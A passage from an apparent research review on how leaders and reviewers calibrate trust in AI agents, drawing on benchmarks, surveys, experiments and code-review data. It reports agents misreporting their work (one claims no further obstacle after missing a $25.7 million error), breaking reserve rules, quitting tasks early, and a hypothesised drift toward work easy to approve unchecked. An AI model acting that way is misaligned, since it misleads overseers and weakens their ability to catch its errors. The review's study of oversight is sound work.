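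Being right every time is a strict requirement, though, and people would struggle to meet it too. The human testers answered 90.8% of the final exam's starting questions correctly. Someone with that accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21% of the time if the errors were independent. An agent with a mediocre consistency score may still be more reliable than the clerk it replaces.

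Agents do much worse on long work tasks than on short questions. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 130 tasks built from the work of finance and healthcare professionals. The finance tasks would take a professional an estimated 16.6 hours on average. An agent receives a short request and a folder of files, and passes only if its work meets every item on an expert's checklist. The median finance checklist has 57.5 items. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 23.9% of its finance attempts and 24.7% of its healthcare attempts, while the median model passed 2.5% and 0.6%.

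A long checklist makes failure likely even for careful work. An agent that met each of 57 items 97.5% of the time, independently, would meet all of them on about 24% of attempts. Nearly all of that agent's attempts would still meet at least 90% of the items, but only 58% of Opus 5.5's finance attempts did, so many of Opus 5.5's failures involved more than one or two missed items.

One of the finance tasks is to decide whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. Someone had entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, which overstated the fund's holding by about $25.7 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors worth a net $132,000 and recommended holding the reports, but it missed the large error and wrote that it had identified no other obstacle. A reviewer who saw that it had caught two subtle errors might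 easily have believed that claim.

An agent with a low pass rate can still be worth using if an expert checks the result. An Opus 5.5 attempt at a finance task cost $11.47 on average, far less than the pay for 16.6 hours of professional work, and even a failed attempt can be a useful draft.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agents had to deal with customers, find the rules that applied and get approval before acting. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on 61.3% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all three tries on only 40% of tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have done so on 23%, so it failed repeatedly on some tasks and handled others dependably. This is better for a company than failures spread evenly across tasks, because a pilot can find the tasks on which the agent keeps failing.

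To succeed in that benchmark, a model also had to follow the rules throughout each run. In four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goal and ended with enough cash in the account, but had earlier let the balance fall below the required reserve. A monthly check of closing balances would have missed all four cases. The strongest models broke rules less often. GPT-6 Sol broke a process or protection rule in 5.3% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 4%, so most of their failures were tasks they did not complete.

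AI agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses. The models completed 90.4% of intermediate goals on the shortest tasks but 46.8% on the longest. They often submitted a final answer with much of the work undone, even though they could have continued. On the computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the rate of complete success fell almost to zero on the longest workflows, while scores for partial progress stayed high. A manager who looks at partial progress could therefore believe an agent is nearly ready for work it almost never finishes.

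These tests don't cover the newest models. Grok 4.5 had the top score, 28.3%, in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which was published in July, and newer Grok models were available by September. Neither Finley and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model on the exam of easy questions. The designers also chose demanding tasks, whereas a company can limit its agents to work they do well. The results show that agents working unsupervised on long, varied tasks would often fail, but they can't show that any particular company has trusted its agents too much.

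### Overconfidence or untested optimism

Showing that a leader is overconfident about an AI agent requires both the leader's estimate of its failure rate and the actual rate, and none of these surveys has both. The closest evidence is the gap between the gains that CFOs reported and the gains that their revenue figures imply. But that gap concerns productivity, not failure rates, and it could exist because gains take time to show up in revenue. The executives' productivity forecasts are optimistic, but nobody has yet tested them against results.

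Some of the answers suggest causes other than overconfidence. The 47% of decision-makers who told EY that their company had bypassed governance knew about the gap in their safeguards. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) attributes the bypassing to faster deployment. In IBM's survey, 80% of technology executives reported AI mandates driven by their chief executive. Such pressure could lead a company to cut safeguards even if everyone running the agents estimates the risk correctly. But executives who admit that their controls are weak may still underestimate the consequences, which the surveys did not ask them to estimate.

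The best evidence of mistaken trust concerns tests that missed problems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey that the technology news outlet VentureBeat ran in August 2026 with 140 of its readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw, at least once in the past year. One such failure in a year may be acceptable, depending on how many releases the company made and how much harm the failure did.

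Confidence also seems to have fallen over the summer. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, 75% told VentureBeat in July that they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards doing so within a year. In August, 56% said so. Only 32% already allowed such changes in August, and they limited this to certain low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

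The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two surveys questioned separate, self-selected groups, and the August figure is based on about 118 people. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but that does not explain the fall, because the share fell even further among such buyers, from 88% to 61%. However, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is hard to believe of one stable population, so the groups probably differed in other ways too.

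Plumb notes that the data don't show why respondents became more cautious. They may have learned from their own failures, as a well-calibrated leader would, or followed a change of mood in the industry. Their spending plans barely changed. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 31% of respondents chose human review in July and 30% in August.

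## Experiments on managers who delegate to AI

Technology buyers became more cautious about AI agents in the summer of 2026, but the surveys could not show why because a lot changed for those buyers at once. An experiment can isolate one cause. Researchers randomly assign managers to receive different information about AI, or different labels for the same piece of work, so any difference in the groups' responses comes from that change or from chance.

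### Changing what managers believe

*Delegating to AI* (2026), a Harvard Business School working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning that is summarised in *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*, contains the closest test of whether beliefs drive delegation. Colaiacovo and Koning asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person. They also asked how likely the founders would be to give that work to a person alone, a person working with AI, or AI alone. They then showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance, chosen at random.

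Founders who saw the optimistic information rated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic information, and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. If the information worked only by changing beliefs about AI's performance, each extra point in a founder's rating raised willingness to delegate by about 0.8 points. At that rate, a founder who overrated AI by 20 points would be 16 points more willing to let it work alone, though larger errors may not have proportionally larger effects. The information could also have worked by suggesting, for example, that other companies already trust AI with their customers.

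Beliefs explained only a minority of the differences between founders. Among those who thought AI matched a skilled person on about half of inquiries, some were far more willing than others to let it work alone. Other concerns listed in the summary, such as damage to the brand and losing sight of the work, could explain some of this gap. Similarly, the finance chief's colleagues in the earlier example would cut the reviewer's post even though they judged the risk of fraud correctly. Some of the unexplained difference is probably noise. A founder who answers 60% today might answer 70% tomorrow, and this inconsistency makes beliefs look less influential than they are.

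The founders also disagreed about how much labour AI had saved them. On average they estimated that without it they would need 55% more employees for the same output, but the median was 17% and the most common answer was zero. Founders who had formally built AI into their workflows put the figure at 91%, compared with 24% where staff used it informally. Formal integration may save more labour, or founders who have reorganised their company around AI may overestimate what it saves. Nobody measured how many employees their companies would have needed without AI.

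These founders run young companies with 16 employees on average, and two thirds of them sell a product that includes generative AI. They only stated what they would do. But unlike participants in most other experiments, they decide how much their companies delegate.

Information about performance had less effect on a larger and more ordinary group of managers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,000 managers in the US and UK from an online panel. They randomly assigned each manager to watch a two-minute video presenting evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces jobs, or neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to expand or slow AI use in their teams.

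The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most managers were already convinced, since about 70% expected AI use in their team to grow over the next year and fewer than 3% expected it to shrink. Among managers whose teams seldom used AI, the video increased willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations. A vendor's success story may therefore have the most influence on managers with the least experience to judge it.

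The video about jobs contained no evidence that AI makes mistakes, yet it reduced intended adoption and advocacy by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it fell below the average of the neutral group. Their hiring plans also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and their willingness to argue for hiring over layoffs did not change. This suggests they were not just giving the answer that seemed decent after a video about layoffs, since they should then have become more protective of their staff too.

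Middle managers can therefore slow a rollout that executives have ordered, for reasons unrelated to the agent's reliability. But the managers answered minutes after watching a video, and "staffing" in this study meant the size of their teams. The managers were not asked separately about people who check AI.

### When the agent is on the organisation chart

The founders in Colaiacovo and Koning's study much preferred a person working with AI to either one alone. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the person checks the AI's work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group tested whether what a company calls its AI affects that checking. The July 2026 version of their paper is titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

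Researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in HR or finance. Each participant had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of the same five documents, which contained planted errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had written the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and another that a human employee called Alex had. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that 813 of the responses were reliable enough to use.

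The label made no significant difference overall, but it did among the roughly 23% of managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers caught about 16% fewer errors when they believed an AI employee had written the documents than when they believed an AI tool had.

That subgroup result needs care. If the 23% share also held among the 813 usable responses, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. Researchers can divide a sample in many ways, and testing ten independent subgroups would give a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if the label had no effect in any of them. The researchers also did not randomly assign companies to put agents on their charts, so the companies that did may have managers who trust AI more or are busier. Still, the missing overall effect does not contradict the subgroup result.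 A 16% drop among 23% of managers averages less than 4% across the sample, which a study of this size could easily miss.

Some reports give the 18% fall in errors caught without saying that it applies only to a subgroup of managers. BCG's page on Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, does this, as does O'Donnell (2026), *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*. An executive who read either would expect the label to harm review everywhere, which the experiment doesn't support.

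If the effect is real, it seems to arise because managers feel less responsible for checking the work. Wiles told HCAMag that the managers did not necessarily think the AI's work was good, but felt that checking it was "already not my job". O'Donnell reports that they were also 44% more likely to pass the documents to someone else for a second look. A leader could therefore weaken review just by adding an agent to the organisation chart, without overrating it. In the staffing model, the best number of reviewers prevents 80% of a $100,000 monthly loss. If those reviewers caught 16% fewer errors, the remaining loss would rise from $20,000 to about $33,000.

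Cost also affects whether people ask for a second review. Krass reports that 98% of the control group asked for one when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly. A finance chief who relies on her staff to escalate doubtful invoices should therefore expect fewer escalations when the people who receive them are short of time. She would also gain little from calling the AI an employee, since Kropp and colleagues found that this did not meaningfully raise people's intention to adopt it.

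Wiles recommends assigning every agent to a named person who answers for its mistakes. The experiment did not test this remedy. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports her view that managers already feel responsible for mistakes by their human staff and by ordinary software, so the remedy is at least plausible.

### Better AI and less careful reviewers

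Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how a better AI can lead to worse decisions, although leaders who buy one usually expect better results from the people and the AI together. Suppose a recruiter values a correct hiring decision at 1 and the effort of checking an application at 0.2, and checking always reveals the right answer. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 to her and checking is worth 0.8, so she checks and gets every decision right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking. Her own payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.85, but her employer gets worse decisions because her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

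This is a simplified version of his model, in which the AI's confidence varies across candidates and the recruiter checks only those it rates with less confidence. The reasoning resembles that of Huang and colleagues, in whose paper unbiased workers also skip checks.

Mistaken beliefs about the AI's accuracy can make decisions more or less accurate. A recruiter who thinks the 75%-accurate AI is right 85% of the time stops checking, and her accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. One who underrates the 85%-accurate AI keeps checking and gets everything right. Dell'Acqua proves that underrating the AI never makes decisions less accurate in his model, but the proof assumes that effort always finds the right answer. Where the AI is better than the person, distrust can make decisions less accurate.

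He then hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, paying them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Each recruiter worked with a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

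Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate judged applications less accurately than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The difference came from more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had the better AI.

The recruiters knew the AI's accuracy, so they were not overconfident about it. A leader who upgrades the agent and assumes that reviewers will stay as careful would be overconfident about the review. Suppose an invoice agent gets 5% of invoices wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, leaving 1% of invoices wrong. If a new model gets 3% wrong but reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors, 1.5% of invoices will still be wrong after review.

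Each group had only about 45 recruiters, who each worked for about an hour, and the algorithms were prediction tools that predate current AI agents. Checking is also clearly worthwhile when an algorithm is 75% or 85% accurate, but at 99% a company might sensibly accept less checking of routine work. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests designs that keep people engaged, such as asking for their judgment before they see the AI's, and notes that Dell'Acqua does not recommend buying worse AI.

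Another remedy is to have people check only some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best arrangement they identified automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from splitting the cases, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. For invoices, that would mean paying those the agent is confident about without review and sending clerks the rest. This would work only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated. An agent that is confidently wrong about a fake supplier would pay it.

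People also relax when an AI is bad at the task they give it. In one experiment, researchers gave consultants a business problem that combined a statistical trap with misleading data. Mollick, who took part in the research, writes that consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI and only 60% to 70% of the time with it. The study first appeared in September 2023, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), and current models might well solve that problem. But companies still have to find out which problems their current agent gets wrong, and the consultants did not notice that the AI was getting theirs wrong.

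### Judging AI by what people find hard

People seem to guess where an AI will fail by thinking about where a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 maths problems from a school assessment. An older version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still predicted that its success rate would fall by about 3 points for every 10 points of extra difficulty for people.

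The same assumption distorted their opinion of the AI, which fell sharply after one failure on an easy problem and rose sharply after one success on a hard one. The results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that it is a mistake to trust an AI because it solved a hard problem.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants delegate 60 tasks, one at a time, to a person or an AI. People succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best choice was to give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants saw the result of every choice, and at the end they decided who should do ten more tasks of each kind.

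When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants gave it all the tasks, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral black box. The neutral presentation also raised the share who split the work correctly from 55% to 73%. Giving the AI all 20 final tasks did little harm here, causing about one more failure on average than splitting them. It would do more harm where one kind of failure is much worse than another, as with a fake supplier. The participants were not managers, but as in the Wiles subgroup, a human-like presentation made people worse at deciding how to use the AI.

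People also project their own preferences onto AI, according to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). In its model, this can distort delegation by people who want to avoid the effort of studying a decision. A finance chief who assumes an agent would handle an unusual payment request as she would might see no need to write a rule for it.

Judging AI by human standards can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot. These answers were all equally useless, but some misread the question in a way that a person might, and others in a way that no person would. Most of the chatbot's other answers were good, but 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the rest.

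Professional recruiters made a similar mistake when they forecast how AI interviews would affect hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 real job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to the recruiters' forecasts. A firm that relied on those forecasts would have decided against using the AI, even though it interviewed well.

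### How beliefs carry over and how slowly they change

A leader's first estimate of an agent's reliability often comes from some other use of AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable when you know nothing else about the new task, but here the AI's accuracy on one task was a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

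Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but about half as much as the evidence justified. The harm from this depends on how strong the starting belief is. In the earlier pilot example, the less certain leader would need four errors instead of three to change her mind if she updated at half speed. The very certain leader's initial certainty is a bigger problem than slow updating.

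Biswas and colleagues also found that whether participants accepted the AI's answer depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was, and that confidence in their own ability reduced their reliance on it only somewhat. In contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they were overprecise about their own information than because they underrated the AI. The tasks may explain the difference. Participants in the first study chose between accepting an answer and working alone, while those in the second had to combine a prediction with their own evidence, so overprecision could affect their decisions more. A finance chief deciding whether to switch on an agent is closer to the first case, and one reviewing its proposed payments is closer to the second.

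Trust does not reliably predict good work, either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured people's trust in delegating to AI before a work session and then graded what they produced. Trust was associated with how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not with how complete or valid it was. One designer with very little trust in AI delegated anyway because the task was outside the designer's field. Surveys of executives' trust in AI may therefore reveal little about how much they delegate or how well it goes.

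### Executives who ask AI for a forecast

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. Participants first looked at a chart of the recent price (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). After making a forecast, some discussed it with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

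The result on overconfidence is stronger than the result on accuracy, because everyone predicted Nvidia's share price over the same period and all the forecasts were judged against one outcome. The same was true of the finance chiefs who answered the Duke survey in any one quarter. Had Nvidia's price jumped, the ChatGPT group's forecasts might have looked accurate.

The AI itself may have been overconfident. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, found that language models extrapolate recent trends in share prices, forecast returns that are too high and give ranges that are too narrow. Managers make some of the same mistakes, so a model may repeat an executive's own errors with more assurance. But the models' forecasts were more pessimistic when based on prices instead of returns, and the executives had started from a price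 chart, so this may not be the whole explanation.

A leader who asks a chatbot how reliable an AI agent will be could get a similarly overconfident answer, though none of these researchers tested that. The effect of peers is easier to use, since a finance chief can ask colleagues to write down their error estimates for the agent before she shows them hers.

### Decisions that these experiments did not observe

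None of these studies changed what senior leaders believed about an agent's reliability and then recorded which safeguards they set, how many reviewers they hired or how fast they rolled the agent out. Colaiacovo and Koning changed the beliefs of people who run companies, but measured only what those people said they would delegate. Wiles and Dell'Acqua observed reviewers checking work, but the work consisted of test documents, and no company stood to lose money from errors the reviewers missed.

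A direct test seems feasible. A vendor whose invoice agent serves a few hundred companies could audit the agent at all of them, then send half of the finance chiefs the agent's error rate on their own invoices immediately and the other half three months later. The vendor's software already stores the payment limits, the approval rules and the share of invoices that the agent pays without human approval, so researchers could see whether the chiefs who had overrated the agent tightened these controls. They would have to ask about the number of reviewers separately. The main obstacle is probably that the vendor would have to pay for an audit showing some customers that its product is worse than they thought.

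## Field data on review where AI does much of the work

Software companies already record much of the data needed to test executives' decisions directly, but not the executives' beliefs. Many of these companies keep their code on GitHub, which logs who proposed each change, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it. Developers propose changes in pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. AI now writes many pull requests, so researchers can see what happens to review when the work grows faster than the number of reviewers.

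### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest of the rise came from AI.

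Review did not keep up. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
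| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares, combined with the 3.1-fold growth, imply that the number of pull requests receiving no human review each month rose about ninefold. People still commented on about two thirds more pull requests a month than before, so they were not reviewing less in total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

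Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Times for all pull requests fell again in early 2026, but only because more of them bypassed commented review.

The technology chief's forecast of output was accurate, and output rose 2.3-fold by the mandate's measure. But the target did not include review, so the company could meet it while people checked a shrinking share of the code.

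### Why a stable revert rate is weak evidence of safety

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at this company, which seems to suggest that the lost review had not been catching much. But reverts count only the errors that somebody noticed:

share reverted = share defective × chance someone notices × chance they fix it by reverting

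Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 4% are defective, and people notice and revert half of the defective ones. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 defective changes a month stay in the product. Now suppose it merges 3,100 changes a month, 6% are defective, and people notice and revert only a third of those. The revert rate is still 2%, but 124 defective changes a month stay in.

People could well become less likely to notice defects when they review less, because reviewing also teaches them how the code is supposed to behave. Some defects, such as security holes, may stay hidden until an attacker finds them. Many of the added changes also date from early 2026, so their defects had only a few months to surface before the study ended.

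People can also repair a defect with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether these fixes were for old bugs or new ones made with AI. In one check, after adjusting for what developers usually did after other changes, they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, though the check counts only fixes by the same person in the same part of the code.

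The revert rate is better evidence about obvious failures. If a page stops loading, customers complain no matter who reviewed the code, so a large rise in such failures would probably have shown up. He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. A technology chief who saw output double while reverts stayed flat might reasonably cut human review further, and would then lose feedback in the same way as a finance chief who cuts her reviewers.

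### Code that waits for people

In most places, extra code does not turn into finished software so easily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (versions published for others to use) by 30%.

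Part of the gap between 180% and 30% arises because the two figures cover different tools. The newest agents, which work alone on a task, can't publish a release, so the 30% comes only from older kinds of tools. Those tools raised coding activity by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks in the work that people still do, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, an illustrative assumption, this gives

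output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

with everything measured relative to its starting level. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

They infer the bottleneck from how the gains shrink at each stage, and did not measure how long reviewers took. Some of the shrinkage could have other causes. AI tools tend to write wordier code, which inflates the early gains, and releases lag behind the code that goes into them. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

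A company with this bottleneck can accept a smaller gain, put more people on review or review less. Demirer recommends moving people and money to the later stages, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. The company that He and colleagues studied added some reviewers but mostly relied on automation.

### Whether AI reviewers free up people

Adding an AI reviewer can leave human reviewers with more work, which an executive might not expect. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied GitHub's introduction of an AI reviewer in February 2025 and its effects on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. People's pull requests went through review faster, but submissions rose sharply, and maintainers had more to review. Over time, human contributions declined, while the number of pull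 requests from automated accounts stayed high, and they took longer to review and merge.

A company can limit what its staff submit, which an open-source project can't easily do. But an output target encourages staff to submit more, so a company that sets one may see a similar rise.

Open-source records also suggest that much AI-written code gets little human review, although the level is uncertain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, of which only about 16% had a recorded review by a person, though maintainers may have read others without recording it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment, compared with about 20% of those written without it. But only 1.3% of the pull requests that AI wrote alone closed without any comment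 or review. The two studies differ on how much review agent-written pull requests get, perhaps because they sampled different projects or counted reviews differently.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. Wordier code would also lower that ratio, even if review were just as careful.

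### How much autonomy experienced users grant

Individual users also decide how closely to watch an agent. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands, but users can let it act without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and the share was over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

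Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells the agent, and one of its models judged which tasks succeeded.

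The comparison by experience has a selection problem. It covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from the agent early on may have stopped using it, which would leave more trusting people among the experienced users.

### Earned trust or complacency

Checking an agent less as its good record grows is reasonable up to a point. A user who has run 750 sessions without a serious error can be fairly sure that such errors are rare, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% per session. At five sessions a day, that rate would mean a serious error every 50 days on average.

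The best evidence for earned trust concerns how well users know the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction when the user seemed to be an expert on the task, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with at least intermediate users ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The people who let the agent do more were therefore often the best able to direct it. But an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether the code worked once people used it.

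Other figures are at least as consistent with complacency as with careful review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That rate could reflect careful reading if nearly all the requests were harmless, but it could equally reflect a habit of clicking "approve". The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

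Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. Among actions taken through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people cared less, but agents are also least reliable on long tasks.

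### The argument that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents gradually destroys the ability to supervise them. Agents produce more than a person can follow, so approval becomes routine. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve without checking.

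Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no new data. The general evidence for automation bias comes from decades of research on older machines. The evidence about AI agents is thinner and consists largely of developers' own accounts. A study they cite on declining mental engagement measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. They present the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown that it happens.

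The claim about skills has some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which reviewers need. The developers were learning something new, though, and experienced reviewers might lose their skills more slowly or not at all.

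Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly people adapt. Finding that out would require following the same reviewers for years.

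Companies can test their own reviewers sooner. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many of them reviewers catch. If experienced users approve more but still catch the planted errors, their trust in the agent is probably justified. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. The doubling mandate was one such target.

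### Missing beliefs and missing companies

He and colleagues had the company's logs but not its executives' estimates of how many defects an automated reviewer would miss, so the logs can't show whether the executives judged automated review correctly, overrated it or knowingly accepted a risk to meet the target. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. If executives also wrote down the defect rate they expected, researchers could compare it with the actual rate.

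The companies in these data are also unusual. The company with the mandate paid for unlimited AI use, agreed to share its records and remained anonymous. A company whose unreviewed code had caused a serious failure would have more reason to refuse to share its records, so the published data probably understate the harm. Companies that kept full human review may also be missing, since they have less to report.

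Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where a team can test a change before using it and often undo it afterwards. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. There appear to be no comparable public data on agents that pay invoices, whose mistakes are harder to reverse and harder for a finance chief to find.

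## Case reports from companies that deployed automated systems

Software logs record what developers did with AI, but not what their leaders expected of it. Case reports sometimes include both, because investigators and journalists look for what leaders said before a system failed. Uber, Waymo, Zillow, Klarna and Amazon each had to decide how much to trust an automated system and how many people should monitor it. Their systems ranged from a model that only predicted house prices to self-driving cars.

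### Uber's test car

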